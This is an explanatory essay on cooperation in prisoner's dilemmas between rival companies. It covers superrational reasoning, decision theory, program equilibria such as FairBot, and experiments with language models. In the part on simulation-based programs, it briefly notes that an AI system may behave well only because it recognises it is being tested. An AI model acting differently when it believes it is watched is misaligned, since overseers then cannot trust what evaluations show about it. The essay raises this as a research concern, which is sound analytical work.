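Scott Buresh's answer is the most instructive. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical and predicted that about a third of the others would cooperate. He calculated that he would earn more by defecting against such a group, so he defected. Hofstadter complained that Buresh had forgotten that the others could do the same calculation. Yet Buresh's prediction was close to the actual share, 30 per cent. His *inclination* was good evidence of what the others would do, but the superrational argument works only if his *final choice* is further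 evidence, after he has taken the inclination into account. The final choice can add very little evidence even when people have very similar inclinations.

Superrational players also don't always cooperate with certainty. Suppose both cooperate with the same probability x. With the payoffs in the letter, each expects 1 + 3x − x², which is highest at x = 1. If T were 8 instead of 5, each would expect 1 + 6x − 4x², and the best x would be 3/4, which gives each player 3.25 rather than the 3 from certain cooperation. *A Case for Cooperation*, an essay on dependence between players, gives the general solution. Randomising beats certain cooperation whenever T + S is more than 2R, because the players then earn more on average when only one of them defects than when both cooperate.

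### When the rival may not reason alike

A company that finds Hofstadter's argument convincing can't be sure that its rival does too. Buhler's *Appendix* to *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* uses two probabilities to work out when a superrational player should cooperate. The first, α, is the probability that the rival's choice mirrors the company's own. The second, Γ, is the probability that the rival cooperates if it doesn't mirror.

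If the company cooperates, the rival cooperates with probability α + (1 − α)Γ. If the company defects, that probability is only (1 − α)Γ. The expected payoffs are therefore

Cooperate: αR + (1 − α)[ΓR + (1 − Γ)S]

Defect: αP + (1 − α)[ΓT + (1 − Γ)P]

Subtracting one from the other, cooperation is better when

α(R − P) > (1 − α)[Γ(T − R) + (1 − Γ)(P − S)]

and dividing both sides by (1 − α)(R − P) gives

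α/(1 − α) > [Γ(T − R) + (1 − Γ)(P − S)] / (R − P)

The left side is the odds that the rival mirrors the company. The numerator on the right is what the company expects to lose by cooperating with a rival that decides independently, and the denominator is what it gains if both switch from defecting to cooperating. If α is 0, the condition reduces to the threshold for independent choices.

In the first payoff table, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The numerator is then Γ + (1 − Γ), or 1, and the denominator is 2. The odds must be better than 1 to 2, so α must exceed 1/3, whatever Γ is. With T = 5, as in Hofstadter's letter, the numerator is 1 + Γ and the condition becomes

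α > (1 + Γ) / (3 + Γ)

The threshold now rises from 1/3 when Γ is 0 to 1/2 when Γ is 1. Cooperation is harder to justify when an independent rival is more likely to cooperate, because the company then gives up more by not exploiting that rival.

Γ drops out of the first case because a company that cooperates loses 1 whether its rival cooperates (3 instead of 4) or defects (0 instead of 1). Each company's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own move and a part that depends on its rival's. Buhler calls such payoffs *additively decomposable*. Cooperating lowers the company's own payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 3, and the threshold is the loss divided by the rival's gain. With T = 5, the company loses 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and 1 by cooperating with a defector, so it has to estimate which it is likely to meet. Buhler leaves open how it should do so.

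The same condition applies to the stag hunt, where a little similarity can be enough to make cooperating worthwhile. If Γ is 1/2, cooperating with an independent rival isn't worthwhile, because the company needs a 2/3 probability that the rival will cooperate. But if α is above 1/5, cooperating has the higher expected payoff.

α is easy to overestimate because people who decide independently often agree. In the experiment where 23 per cent of Charness and colleagues' students cooperated, two students drawn at random would make the same choice about 65 per cent of the time, even if their choices had nothing to do with each other. What counts is how much *more* likely the rival is to cooperate if the company does than if it doesn't. Under Buhler's assumptions, that difference is exactly α.

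### Kindness, correlation and prediction

Correlation alone does not necessarily justify cooperation. In one example, two strangers from distant civilisations meet only once. Each can cooperate, which gives it a 1 per cent chance of dying, or defect, which gives the other a 2 per cent chance of dying. Defecting always lowers a player's own risk, but each faces a 1 per cent risk if both cooperate and 2 per cent if both defect, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

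A player might cooperate out of kindness. If it values the other's survival at k times its own, cooperating is worthwhile when k is above 1/2, because cooperating spares the other player twice the risk that the cooperator takes on. A player that doesn't care about the other might still cooperate because their choices are correlated, if the correlation α is above 1/2.

A player might also cooperate because the other has tried to predict its choice and will cooperate only with somebody it expects to cooperate. I can be quite unlike you and still know you well. This reason, reciprocity, therefore works through the accuracy of a prediction and doesn't need the two players to think alike. Let β be the increase in the other's probability of cooperating that comes through its prediction. The reasons then roughly add up, and the player should cooperate if

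k + α + β > 1/2

In the first payoff table, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the rival 3, the sum has to exceed about 1/3. This rule is approximate because it leaves out the rival's cost of cooperating, which a kind player should also count. Putting k into the payoffs and using Buhler's condition gives exact figures. With goodwill of k = 0.2, the α a company needs falls from 1/3 to 1/7. A company with k = −0.2, which wants to be ahead of its rival, needs an α of 1/2.

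Nobody has a good way to estimate α. It is probably above zero, since two players in the same position are likely to share some habits of thought, but it could be extremely small. It may also be lower if the company has already watched several others face the same decision, because it has then learned most of what it could infer about its rival from its own choice. A company that puts α at 1/3 for a rival it knows only from the outside is therefore making a strong claim. β is no easier to rely on, because it requires a rival that can predict the company well and acts on the prediction, and people can rarely predict strangers that well.

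### Whether correlation counts as a reason

Buhler's condition follows *evidential decision theory* in comparing what the company can expect *given that* it cooperates with what it can expect *given that* it defects. Under *causal decision theory*, a player considers only what its choice would cause. If the company's choice can't influence its rival's, the company must then use the same probability of the rival cooperating for both options, and the dominance argument for defecting holds however large α is.

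The disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory began with Newcomb's problem. A player can take or leave $1,000 in a transparent box. The player also gets an opaque box, which contains $1 million if a reliable predictor has predicted that the player will leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Evidential theorists leave the $1,000 because people who do so usually get the million. Causal theorists take it because their choice can't change what is already in the opaque box.

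Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if the other doesn't take his $1,000. The other prisoner stands in for the predictor. One way to predict what somebody will do is to watch a replica of him in the same position, and a fellow prisoner can serve as a replica, though usually a poor one.

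The theories may disagree even when the prediction is poor. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Lewis showed that the theories disagree once the average reliability of the prediction exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 here, barely better than a coin toss. His threshold is equivalent to Buhler's for these payoffs, since the average reliability is (1 + α)/2 and the condition becomes α > r. It is so low because Lewis made the benefit a thousand times the cost. In the first payoff table, r is 1/3, so the prediction has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Below that, evidential and causal theorists both defect.

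Lewis himself would defect even if the two prisoners were certain to decide alike. He argued that defecting would leave him better off than cooperating, because his choice would not affect the other prisoner's.

Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagined a universe with two matching halves and a double of himself in the other half. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and says it is as good as true causation for ensuring that things get done. That is plausible for a perfect double, but a rival company is at best roughly similar, so one company's choice never guarantees the other's.

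Evidential theorists also point out that two of them who know they are alike get 3 each in the first table, while two causal theorists get 1 each. A causal theorist can reply that the first pair did well because each had a cooperative rival, and that either would have got 4 by defecting against the same rival. Exact twins know that one will never defect while the other cooperates, and the dispute is largely about whether that outcome should count. Causal theorists think it should, because either player could have defected and the other's choice would have stayed the same.

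*A Case for Cooperation* reports another objection from economists, that this kind of cooperator is engaged in motivated reasoning: it wants its rival to cooperate, so it persuades itself that the rival will do whatever it does. The essay's reply is that two choices can share causes, such as a similar upbringing or the same information, without either influencing the other. This makes it reasonable to think that rivals' choices could be correlated, but it doesn't show that the correlation is large, and the essay's own model implies that the correlation can vanish once a player has observed the shared causes.

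Binmore, who regards cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma as irrational, argues that a player in a game between computing machines must be able to consider that its opponent reasons differently. A player that assumes from the start that its opponent will act as it does has ruled out the case in which defecting would benefit it.

### Dependency equilibria

Hofstadter's argument is about what one player should choose. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) tried to fit the same idea into game theory by changing the definition of an equilibrium. In a *dependency equilibrium*, unlike a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices can be correlated. Each player calculates its expected payoff conditional on each of its own actions, and takes with positive probability only actions for which that payoff is highest.

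Spohn's dilemma has T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose each player cooperates half the time overall, with probability 3/4 if the other cooperates and 1/4 if the other defects. The expected payoff is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 from cooperating and 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5 from defecting. Because these are equal, this is a dependency equilibrium. The two probabilities differ by 1/2, which is also Buhler's threshold for these payoffs.

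Mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium. The definition depends on what would follow from a defection, but here defection never occurs, so Spohn gives it a very small probability and lets that probability shrink towards zero. If the other player also defects in those rare cases, a defector can expect 1 and a cooperator 2, so cooperating is the better choice. Spohn proves that any pair of definite choices is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium.

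Robert Aumann's older idea of *correlated equilibrium* also allows the players' choices to depend on each other, but it doesn't sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. A mediator draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only its own part. A player told to cooperate would always get more by defecting while the other follows instructions.

Spohn at first set his idea aside as doubtful, and he admits that dependency equilibria look like causal nonsense, since each player's choice seems to depend on the other's. He replies that both decisions may have a common cause. In his account, the players can keep their decisions entangled and cooperate, or break the entanglement and defect. A causal theorist will ask why a player who can break it shouldn't do so at the last moment, and Spohn only sketches an answer in his paper.

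His approach improves on Hofstadter's in one way, because it doesn't require a symmetric game. He also finds the simple argument from similarity "too quick", since two players who both defect have acted alike too. His new definition has the same problem, though. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection still counts as one, and the players still need a reason to expect mutual cooperation instead.

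### Rivals who only look similar

One objection is that if superrational players cooperate with anybody who seems to reason as they do, others can gain by imitating them and then defecting. To test this with the first payoff table, suppose a share m of the companies that look superrational really are, and the rest are imitators that always defect. For a genuinely superrational company, α is m and Γ is 0, so it cooperates as long as m is above 1/3.

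A genuine company then earns 3m on average, and an imitator earns 4m + (1 − m), or 3m + 1, so the imitator always earns 1 more. If m is 0.8, for example, the genuine company earns 2.4 and the imitator earns 3.4. If investors reward whichever kind of company earns more, imitators will become more common until m falls to 1/3. After that, the genuine companies defect as well, and every company earns 1.

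Hofstadter argued that when a superrational player is tempted to defect, the other superrational players will be tempted too, and if that player gives in, so will they. This argument doesn't apply to the imitators, whose choices aren't correlated with anyone else's.

Being able to spot imitators would help. Let d be the probability that a genuine company recognises an imitator and defects against it, and suppose it never mistakes another genuine company for one. Genuine companies then earn at least as much as imitators when

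d ≥ 1 / (1 + 2m)

When the share of genuine companies, m, is 0.8, catching about 38 per cent of imitators is enough to protect cooperation, but when m is 1/3, the figure rises to 60 per cent. A detection rate of 50 per cent therefore protects cooperation only if genuine companies are in the majority. If genuine companies start in the minority at that rate, imitators earn more than they do, and the share of genuine companies shrinks further.

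In *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006), Binmore rejects the idea that people can reliably show one another how they are disposed to act, which game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He remarks that any newspaper is full of examples of successful deceit. Software could be easier to read than people. *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* studies machine-learning agents that are only partly transparent to one another, and describes this as more realistic than letting them read each other's code in full.

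Doubt can undermine cooperation even if there are no imitators. Hofstadter describes a game suggested by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. This is a stag hunt, and holding back earns more on average if the chance that all nineteen others do so is above 1/10. If they decide independently, that requires each of them to be at least about 89 per cent likely to hold back.

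Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should push, but Wolf said he would push without qualms. A player might first worry that one of the others will waver, then notice that she is wavering herself and conclude that the rest probably are too, which makes pushing look even wiser. Hofstadter calls this *reverberant doubt*. It resembles the spread of fear in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, except that a player also treats her own hesitation as evidence about the others. Her doubts therefore alarm her more when she believes more strongly that the others think as she does.

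### How people reason about an unknown choice

People sometimes behave as if their own choice could influence the other player's. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, compared what people did in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew the other player's move and when they didn't. Many defected when they knew the move, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates decision theory's *sure-thing principle*, under which someone who would make the same choice whichever way a fact turned out should also make it without knowing the fact.

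A causal theorist has to call this pattern an error, but an evidential theorist doesn't, because before a player knows the other's move, her own cooperation may be evidence that the other has cooperated too. Once she knows the move, her choice can't be evidence about it, and she should defect. The choices alone can't tell us whether people were following that argument or hadn't thought the problem through.

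Shafir and Tversky favour the second explanation and support it with evidence from other decisions. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992), they suggest that people are often reluctant to work out what they would do under each possible outcome. When the researchers made people aware of their preferences under each outcome, the choices obeyed the sure-thing principle. Evidential reasoners in a prisoner's dilemma shouldn't respond to such a reminder, because they already know that they would defect if they learned the other player's choice, whatever it was.

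Schneider and Shields's students don't show the effect. If it were common, they should have cooperated more when they didn't know the other player's move, but they cooperated slightly less than they did in reply to cooperation. But Schneider and Shields asked each player for a reply to both possible opening moves, which may have led them to think through the outcomes in the way that makes the effect disappear. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) closely repeated Tversky and Shafir's problems about gambles and holidays, but those problems have no second player, so they can't show what happens in the dilemma.

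Habit may explain much of the cooperation among beginners. Binmore reports that somewhat over half of people cooperate in a first prisoner's dilemma, though the experiments with different payoffs show that this figure can vary a lot. He thinks the game triggers social norms that people learned in repeated dealings, where others can punish a cheat. When people play similar games repeatedly with new partners, he reports, about 90 per cent end up contributing nothing. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, similarly explains the two intuitions about Newcomb's problem by arguing that leaving the thousand is right if the problem will recur indefinitely, while taking it is right if the problem happens once.

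The decline in cooperation doesn't rule out superrational reasoning, since a player who kept meeting defectors would also learn that others don't mirror her choices. Under either explanation, a rival company that cooperates the first time, out of habit or because it hasn't thought the matter through, may well stop once its managers have worked out what they would do in each case.

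## Players who can read one another's decision rule

A company that reasons from similarity still has to guess how its rival will decide. Suppose instead that each company lets a computer program decide, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. The payoffs are still those of the first table, and the companies meet only once. But each company now chooses a program rather than a move, and the rival's program can react to that choice. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium of this larger game a *program equilibrium*.

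The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory doesn't arise for these companies, because a company that submits a different program causes its rival's program to act differently. A causal theorist can therefore favour a cooperative program too.

### A program that cooperates with its copies

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the rival's code matches its own character for character, and otherwise defects. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. Two companies that both submit CliqueBot get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, so the company that switched gets 1 at most. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible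 but doesn't guarantee it.

CliqueBot never gets the sucker's payoff, but it defects against almost everybody. Howard and McAfee each published a version in the 1980s, one in the programming language BASIC and the other as a formula in the theory of computable functions. The two follow the same rule, yet they would defect against each other because their texts differ. A company could add a list of acceptable rivals to its program, but its programmers would have to think of every acceptable rival in advance.

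### Cooperation by proof

LaVictoire and colleagues wanted a program that could decide whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar rival. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the rival's program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so its choice depends on what the rival's code does rather than how the code is worded.

Against FairBot, a player gains nothing by submitting a program that always defects. As long as FairBot's axioms prove only true statements, they cannot prove that this program will cooperate. FairBot therefore defects, and the player gets 1 instead of the 3 that submitting another FairBot would have earned. For the same reason, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it.

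Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and both searches for a proof might seem bound to fail. They succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. This is surprising because it means that even a trustworthy system can prove "if this has a proof, it is true" only about statements that it can prove anyway.

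The argument for the two FairBots then goes as follows:

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true.
3. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have one, so by step 2 both are true.
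4. This reasoning uses only the two programs' code and elementary logic, so the formal system can reproduce it. The system therefore proves that if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

The two FairBots can have different authors and be written in different programming languages. Like Hofstadter's superrational players, they reach the same choice by reasoning about each other, but they read each other's code, so they don't have to assume that they are alike.

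FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 4 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof, that the rival would defect against a committed defector. It cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but not with unconditional cooperators. The second proof needs slightly stronger axioms than the first. To prove that FairBot would defect against a committed defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot can't find a proof that the defector would cooperate. Ordinary arithmetic can't establish this without the extra assumption that it is consistent.

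LaVictoire and colleagues' programs have unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real program has. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs that a computer could run, using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A program with a limit needs a rule for what to do when its search fails, and the choice matters a lot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares a program that defects unless it can prove that its rival cooperates with one that cooperates unless it can prove that its rival defects. If both have the same limit, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite choices when they meet. The first program never gets the sucker's payoff, so it must be the one that defects,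 and it gets 4 while the other gets 0, however long both are allowed to search.

### Running the rival's program

A program could also find out what its rival will do by running the rival's code. But if that code responds by running the first program, which runs the rival's code again, neither ever finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld found a solution, which he called *robust program equilibrium*. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the rival's code. Otherwise it simulates the rival playing against it and copies the rival's move.

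If ε is 0.05, a chain of such programs running one another is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates without running its opponent, and each earlier program copies the one after it, so two of these programs always cooperate with each other. They cooperate with an opponent that always defects only 5 per cent of the time. That opponent earns 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 on average, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

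This works only if the rival's program cannot tell a simulation from the real game. Suppose a cheating program recognises a share w of simulations, cooperates in those, and defects otherwise. Leaving ε aside, it earns 1 + 3w, so cheating earns more than cooperating if w is above 2/3. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, guard against this in their version by hiding from each program how far down the chain it is. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same problem for tests of AI systems, since a system may behave well only because it has recognised the test.

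Having more than two players creates another problem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes how, with three players, each program runs two others, each of which runs two more, so the number of simulations doubles at each level. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by giving every program the same random signal, so that they all stop simulating at the same level.

### Seeing only how alike two programs are

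In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium*, each program has much less information about the other. It receives only one number, a noisy measure of how differently the two programs make the current decision. In the paper's main example, which has the same payoffs as the first table, each company picks a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two companies' thresholds plus noise. The noise is drawn separately for each program and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

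If both companies choose a threshold of 1, there is no gap, the noise never exceeds 1 and both always cooperate. If one company lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, it also opens a gap of 0.1. Its program then cooperates only when its noise is below 0.8, and the rival's only when its noise is below 0.9. The company gets 3 each time the rival cooperates, plus 1 each time the company itself defects, so it earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9 on average, less than the 3 it would have earned by keeping its threshold at 1.

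The company's own cooperation fell by 20 percentage points and the rival's by only 10. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if the rival's cooperation is worth at least twice as much to the company as its own cooperation costs. The equilibria also depend on how the noise is distributed. If the noise follows a bell curve and the benefit is exactly twice the cost, no equilibrium has a threshold above the middle of the curve, so neither program cooperates more than half the time.

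These equilibria are also hard to find by trial and error. In 26 runs, two neural networks with random starting points took turns learning the best reply to each other, and they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents. Of these runs, 26 reached an equilibrium with partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

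A company can also fool a measure of similarity that captures the wrong thing. If it copied everything in its rival's program except the final choice, a crude measure would rate the two programs as nearly identical. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap their program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the rival, equilibria in definite choices of program give only the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Partial visibility therefore helps only if a player can't change what it will do without changing what its rival sees.

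### Private facts that a player wants to protect

So far, both companies have known each other's payoffs. A company's code can show how it decides without showing the private facts that affect the decision, such as its costs, which the company may have good reasons to keep secret.

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries close to war over territory. The first country offers to divide it without knowing whether the second country's army is strong or weak. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little to satisfy a strong opponent, which then fights. A strong opponent could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could then attack, so it keeps them out and the two countries go to war.

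DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that discloses private facts only if the other side's program discloses its own and is bound to take the agreed action. The second country could then let the inspectors in on the condition that the first country's program offered an acceptable split and ruled out an attack on the weak point. Such programs can support, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each type at least what it could get if the other players joined in punishing it. This includes every outcome that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off.

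The result assumes that a player may refuse to reveal its type but can't pretend to be another type. Without this assumption, a weak country could claim to be strong, and the only outcomes left would be those in which no type gains by lying. Cheats can also exploit the practical version slightly, because it sometimes cooperates without checking, as Oesterheld's program does. If ε is 0.01, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

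A player would also have to show that the code it has shared is the code that makes its decisions. Sharing that code could reveal the facts the player wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies would read each other in full and report only their decisions. If a copy tried to pass on a secret without permission, the environment would erase its contents.

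### Tests with language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can play these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code.

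That accuracy would probably be enough to support cooperation if it held for programs written to deceive the reader, but the 239 test programs weren't written to do that. Suppose a program cooperates if it judges its rival to be cooperative, and its judgement is right with probability a, whichever kind of rival it meets. With the payoffs in the first table, two such programs earn 1 + 2a each, and a committed defector who meets one earns 1 + 3(1 − a). Cooperating is therefore the better choice if a is above 3/5.

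Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs against each other, in ten runs of ten rounds. In every round, each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, which then played a ten-move game. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, and later relied mainly on their opponents' past moves. Because the game was repeated, cooperation could have survived without anyone reading code, so the experiment is only weak evidence about program equilibrium.

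Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and sampled each decision ten times. Without a similarity score, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. Six always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.

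Most of the models were also easy to fool. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five treated it as noise. Even those two cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time when the meaningless score was 100 per cent. A rival might be able to exploit such a model just by showing it a high score. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on signals that nobody can verify.

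### Why companies and states can't be read like programs

Duclaux and colleagues suggest that a company's bylaws or a country's constitution could serve as a program. These documents are public, but they leave most decisions to directors and ministers. Two companies with identical bylaws could make opposite choices about when to release a product, so a rival could not predict either choice from the bylaws. Directors can also change their minds without changing the bylaws, and because rivals cannot see this happen, the players are back in the ordinary game.

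A rival cannot simulate a company, as one program can simulate another, to see what it would do. It can ask the board how the company would respond to a joint pause, but the board knows the question is hypothetical and can give whatever answer suits it. Inspectors can look at some of what a company does, but companies, like a country with a weak point to hide, have secrets they do not want inspectors to find.

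Reading the code of an AI developer's model wouldn't reveal whether the company intends to release it, because managers make that decision. Even if companies delegated such decisions to AI agents, DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated beforehand. They conclude that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have both the transparency and the ability to commit that their solution requires. For now, a company has to infer how a rival decides from less direct evidence, such as the rival's past behavior.

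## Repeated encounters and reputation

Companies that release a new product every year repeatedly choose between testing and releasing early, and each can see what the other did before. If a company releases early this year, its rival may never wait for it again. That risk can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, and even when the rival is probably a committed defector.

### Games with no fixed end

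Suppose two companies play the prisoner's dilemma every year, with no fixed last year. With probability q, the rival is a *grim* conditional cooperator, which tests every year until the company releases early, then releases early every year after that. Otherwise the rival is a committed defector. The company multiplies next year's payoff by a weight δ between 0 and 1, the following year's payoff by δ², and so on. A low δ can mean that the company is impatient, or that the game may well end before the next year.

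The company can test in the first year and keep testing for as long as its rival does. If the rival is a grim cooperator, the company earns R every year, for a total of R/(1 − δ). If the rival is a committed defector, the company earns S in the first year and P every year after that, for a total of S + δP/(1 − δ).

If the company always releases early instead, it gets T + δP/(1 − δ) against a grim cooperator and P/(1 − δ) against a committed defector. Testing first is therefore at least as good when

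q[δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − R)] ≥ (1 − q)(P − S)

The expression in square brackets is the company's gain from keeping a cooperator's trust. The company receives an extra R − P in every later year but gives up the T − R it could have gained immediately by defecting. The right side is the expected loss from trusting a defector for one year. If δ is 0, future payoffs have no value and the condition is the same as for a single encounter.

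With the payoffs in the first table, the condition simplifies to q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ). The next table compares it with the result for the stag hunt.

| Weight on the next round (δ) | q needed in the prisoner's dilemma | q needed in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no q is enough | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 0.9 | 1/18 | 2/21 |

At δ = 0.9, a company with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs should test its rival by cooperating in the first year, even if it is 94 per cent sure that the rival is a committed defector. Trusting a defector loses the company 1 point once, while trusting a rival that cooperates in return gains it 2 points a year for as long as the game lasts.

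The weight δ also depends on how quickly each company can respond to the other. Suppose a company counts a payoff one year away at half its value. If it sees its rival's choice only once a year, q has to be at least 1/2. If the companies choose and see each other's choices monthly, with monthly payoffs in the same proportions, δ is about 0.94 and q need only be about 3 per cent. Both figures assume that each company sees the other's choices correctly, since a grim rival that mistook cooperation for defection even once would defect for ever.

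### Rivals of unknown patience

A selfish rival will play the grim strategy only if it is patient enough and confident enough that the other player will cooperate. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study this problem with the same payoffs as the first table. Each player knows its own δ but not the other's, and either plays the grim strategy or always defects. A player with discount factor δ cooperates only if it believes the other will cooperate with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2δ), so more patient players need less confidence in their rivals.

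In one of their examples, each player's δ is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, independently of the other's. A player with δ = 1/4 never cooperates. A player with δ = 1/2 needs at least a 1/2 chance that the other will cooperate, and one with δ = 3/4 needs only a 1/6 chance. If everyone with a δ of 1/2 or more plans to cooperate, each player has a 2/3 chance of meeting a cooperator, so this is an equilibrium. There is another equilibrium in which only players with δ = 3/4 cooperate, because the chance of meeting a cooperator is then 1/3, which is enough for them but too low for players with δ = 1/2. Two companies that both have δ = 1/2 could therefore cooperate for ever or not at all, depending on which equilibrium they expect others to follow.

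Patient rivals may still fail to cooperate if each doubts the other's patience. In another example, a player with δ = 3/4 is sure that the other's δ is 1/4, and a player with δ = 1/2 is sure that the other's is also 1/2. Only players with δ = 1/2 can cooperate. Two players with δ = 3/4 would both defect, even though they are the most patient pair possible, because each wrongly believes the other is too impatient to cooperate.

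Maor and Solan chose the grim strategy because it is simple, but they point out that it doesn't always produce the most cooperation. In some cases where grim players could never cooperate, players using other strategies could signal to each other for a few rounds and then cooperate.

### Backward induction

The threat of losing future cooperation is weaker if both companies know when the game will end. Suppose they know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation left to protect, so both defect. In the ninth, both know that they will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so they defect in the ninth too. The same argument applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. This reasoning, called *backward induction*, works just as well for a thousand rounds as for ten. Over ten rounds, it leaves each company with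 10 points instead of the 30 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Backward induction doesn't have this effect in a stag hunt. The last round of a repeated stag hunt has two equilibria, so the companies can plan to cooperate in that round if both have cooperated until then, and not to cooperate otherwise.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found the backward induction result for the prisoner's dilemma disturbing, because people in experiments often cooperate for much of a game whose length they know. They noticed that backward induction requires it to be *common knowledge* that both players are selfish and rational, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. They showed that a small doubt about this can restore cooperation for most of the game.

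### How a small doubt restores cooperation

In Kreps and colleagues' main model, the company thinks there is a small probability q that its rival can only play *tit-for-tat*. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The rival is in fact selfish, and it knows about the company's doubt. Players add up their payoffs without discounting, so δ is 1.

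Kreps and colleagues simplify the algebra by setting the payoff for mutual defection at 0 and the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1. A player who defects alone gets a, which is more than 1, and a player who cooperates alone gets b, which is negative. The first table is a case of their game, because subtracting 1 from every payoff and halving the result gives a = 1.5 and b = −0.5.

They prove that the selfish rival will imitate tit-for-tat until near the end. With n rounds left, the argument runs as follows:

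1. If it becomes common knowledge that the rival is selfish, backward induction applies. Both players defect in every remaining round and get 0.
2. If the company defected in the last round, a selfish rival defects in this one. A tit-for-tat player would never cooperate at this point, so by cooperating the rival would give itself away.
3. If the company cooperated in the last round, it can go on cooperating until the rival first defects, and then defect for good. That earns n against tit-for-tat and b at worst against a selfish rival, so the company can expect at least qn + b.
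4. If the company defected in the last round, it can win back a tit-for-tat player by cooperating once at a cost of no more than b. It can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) + 2b.
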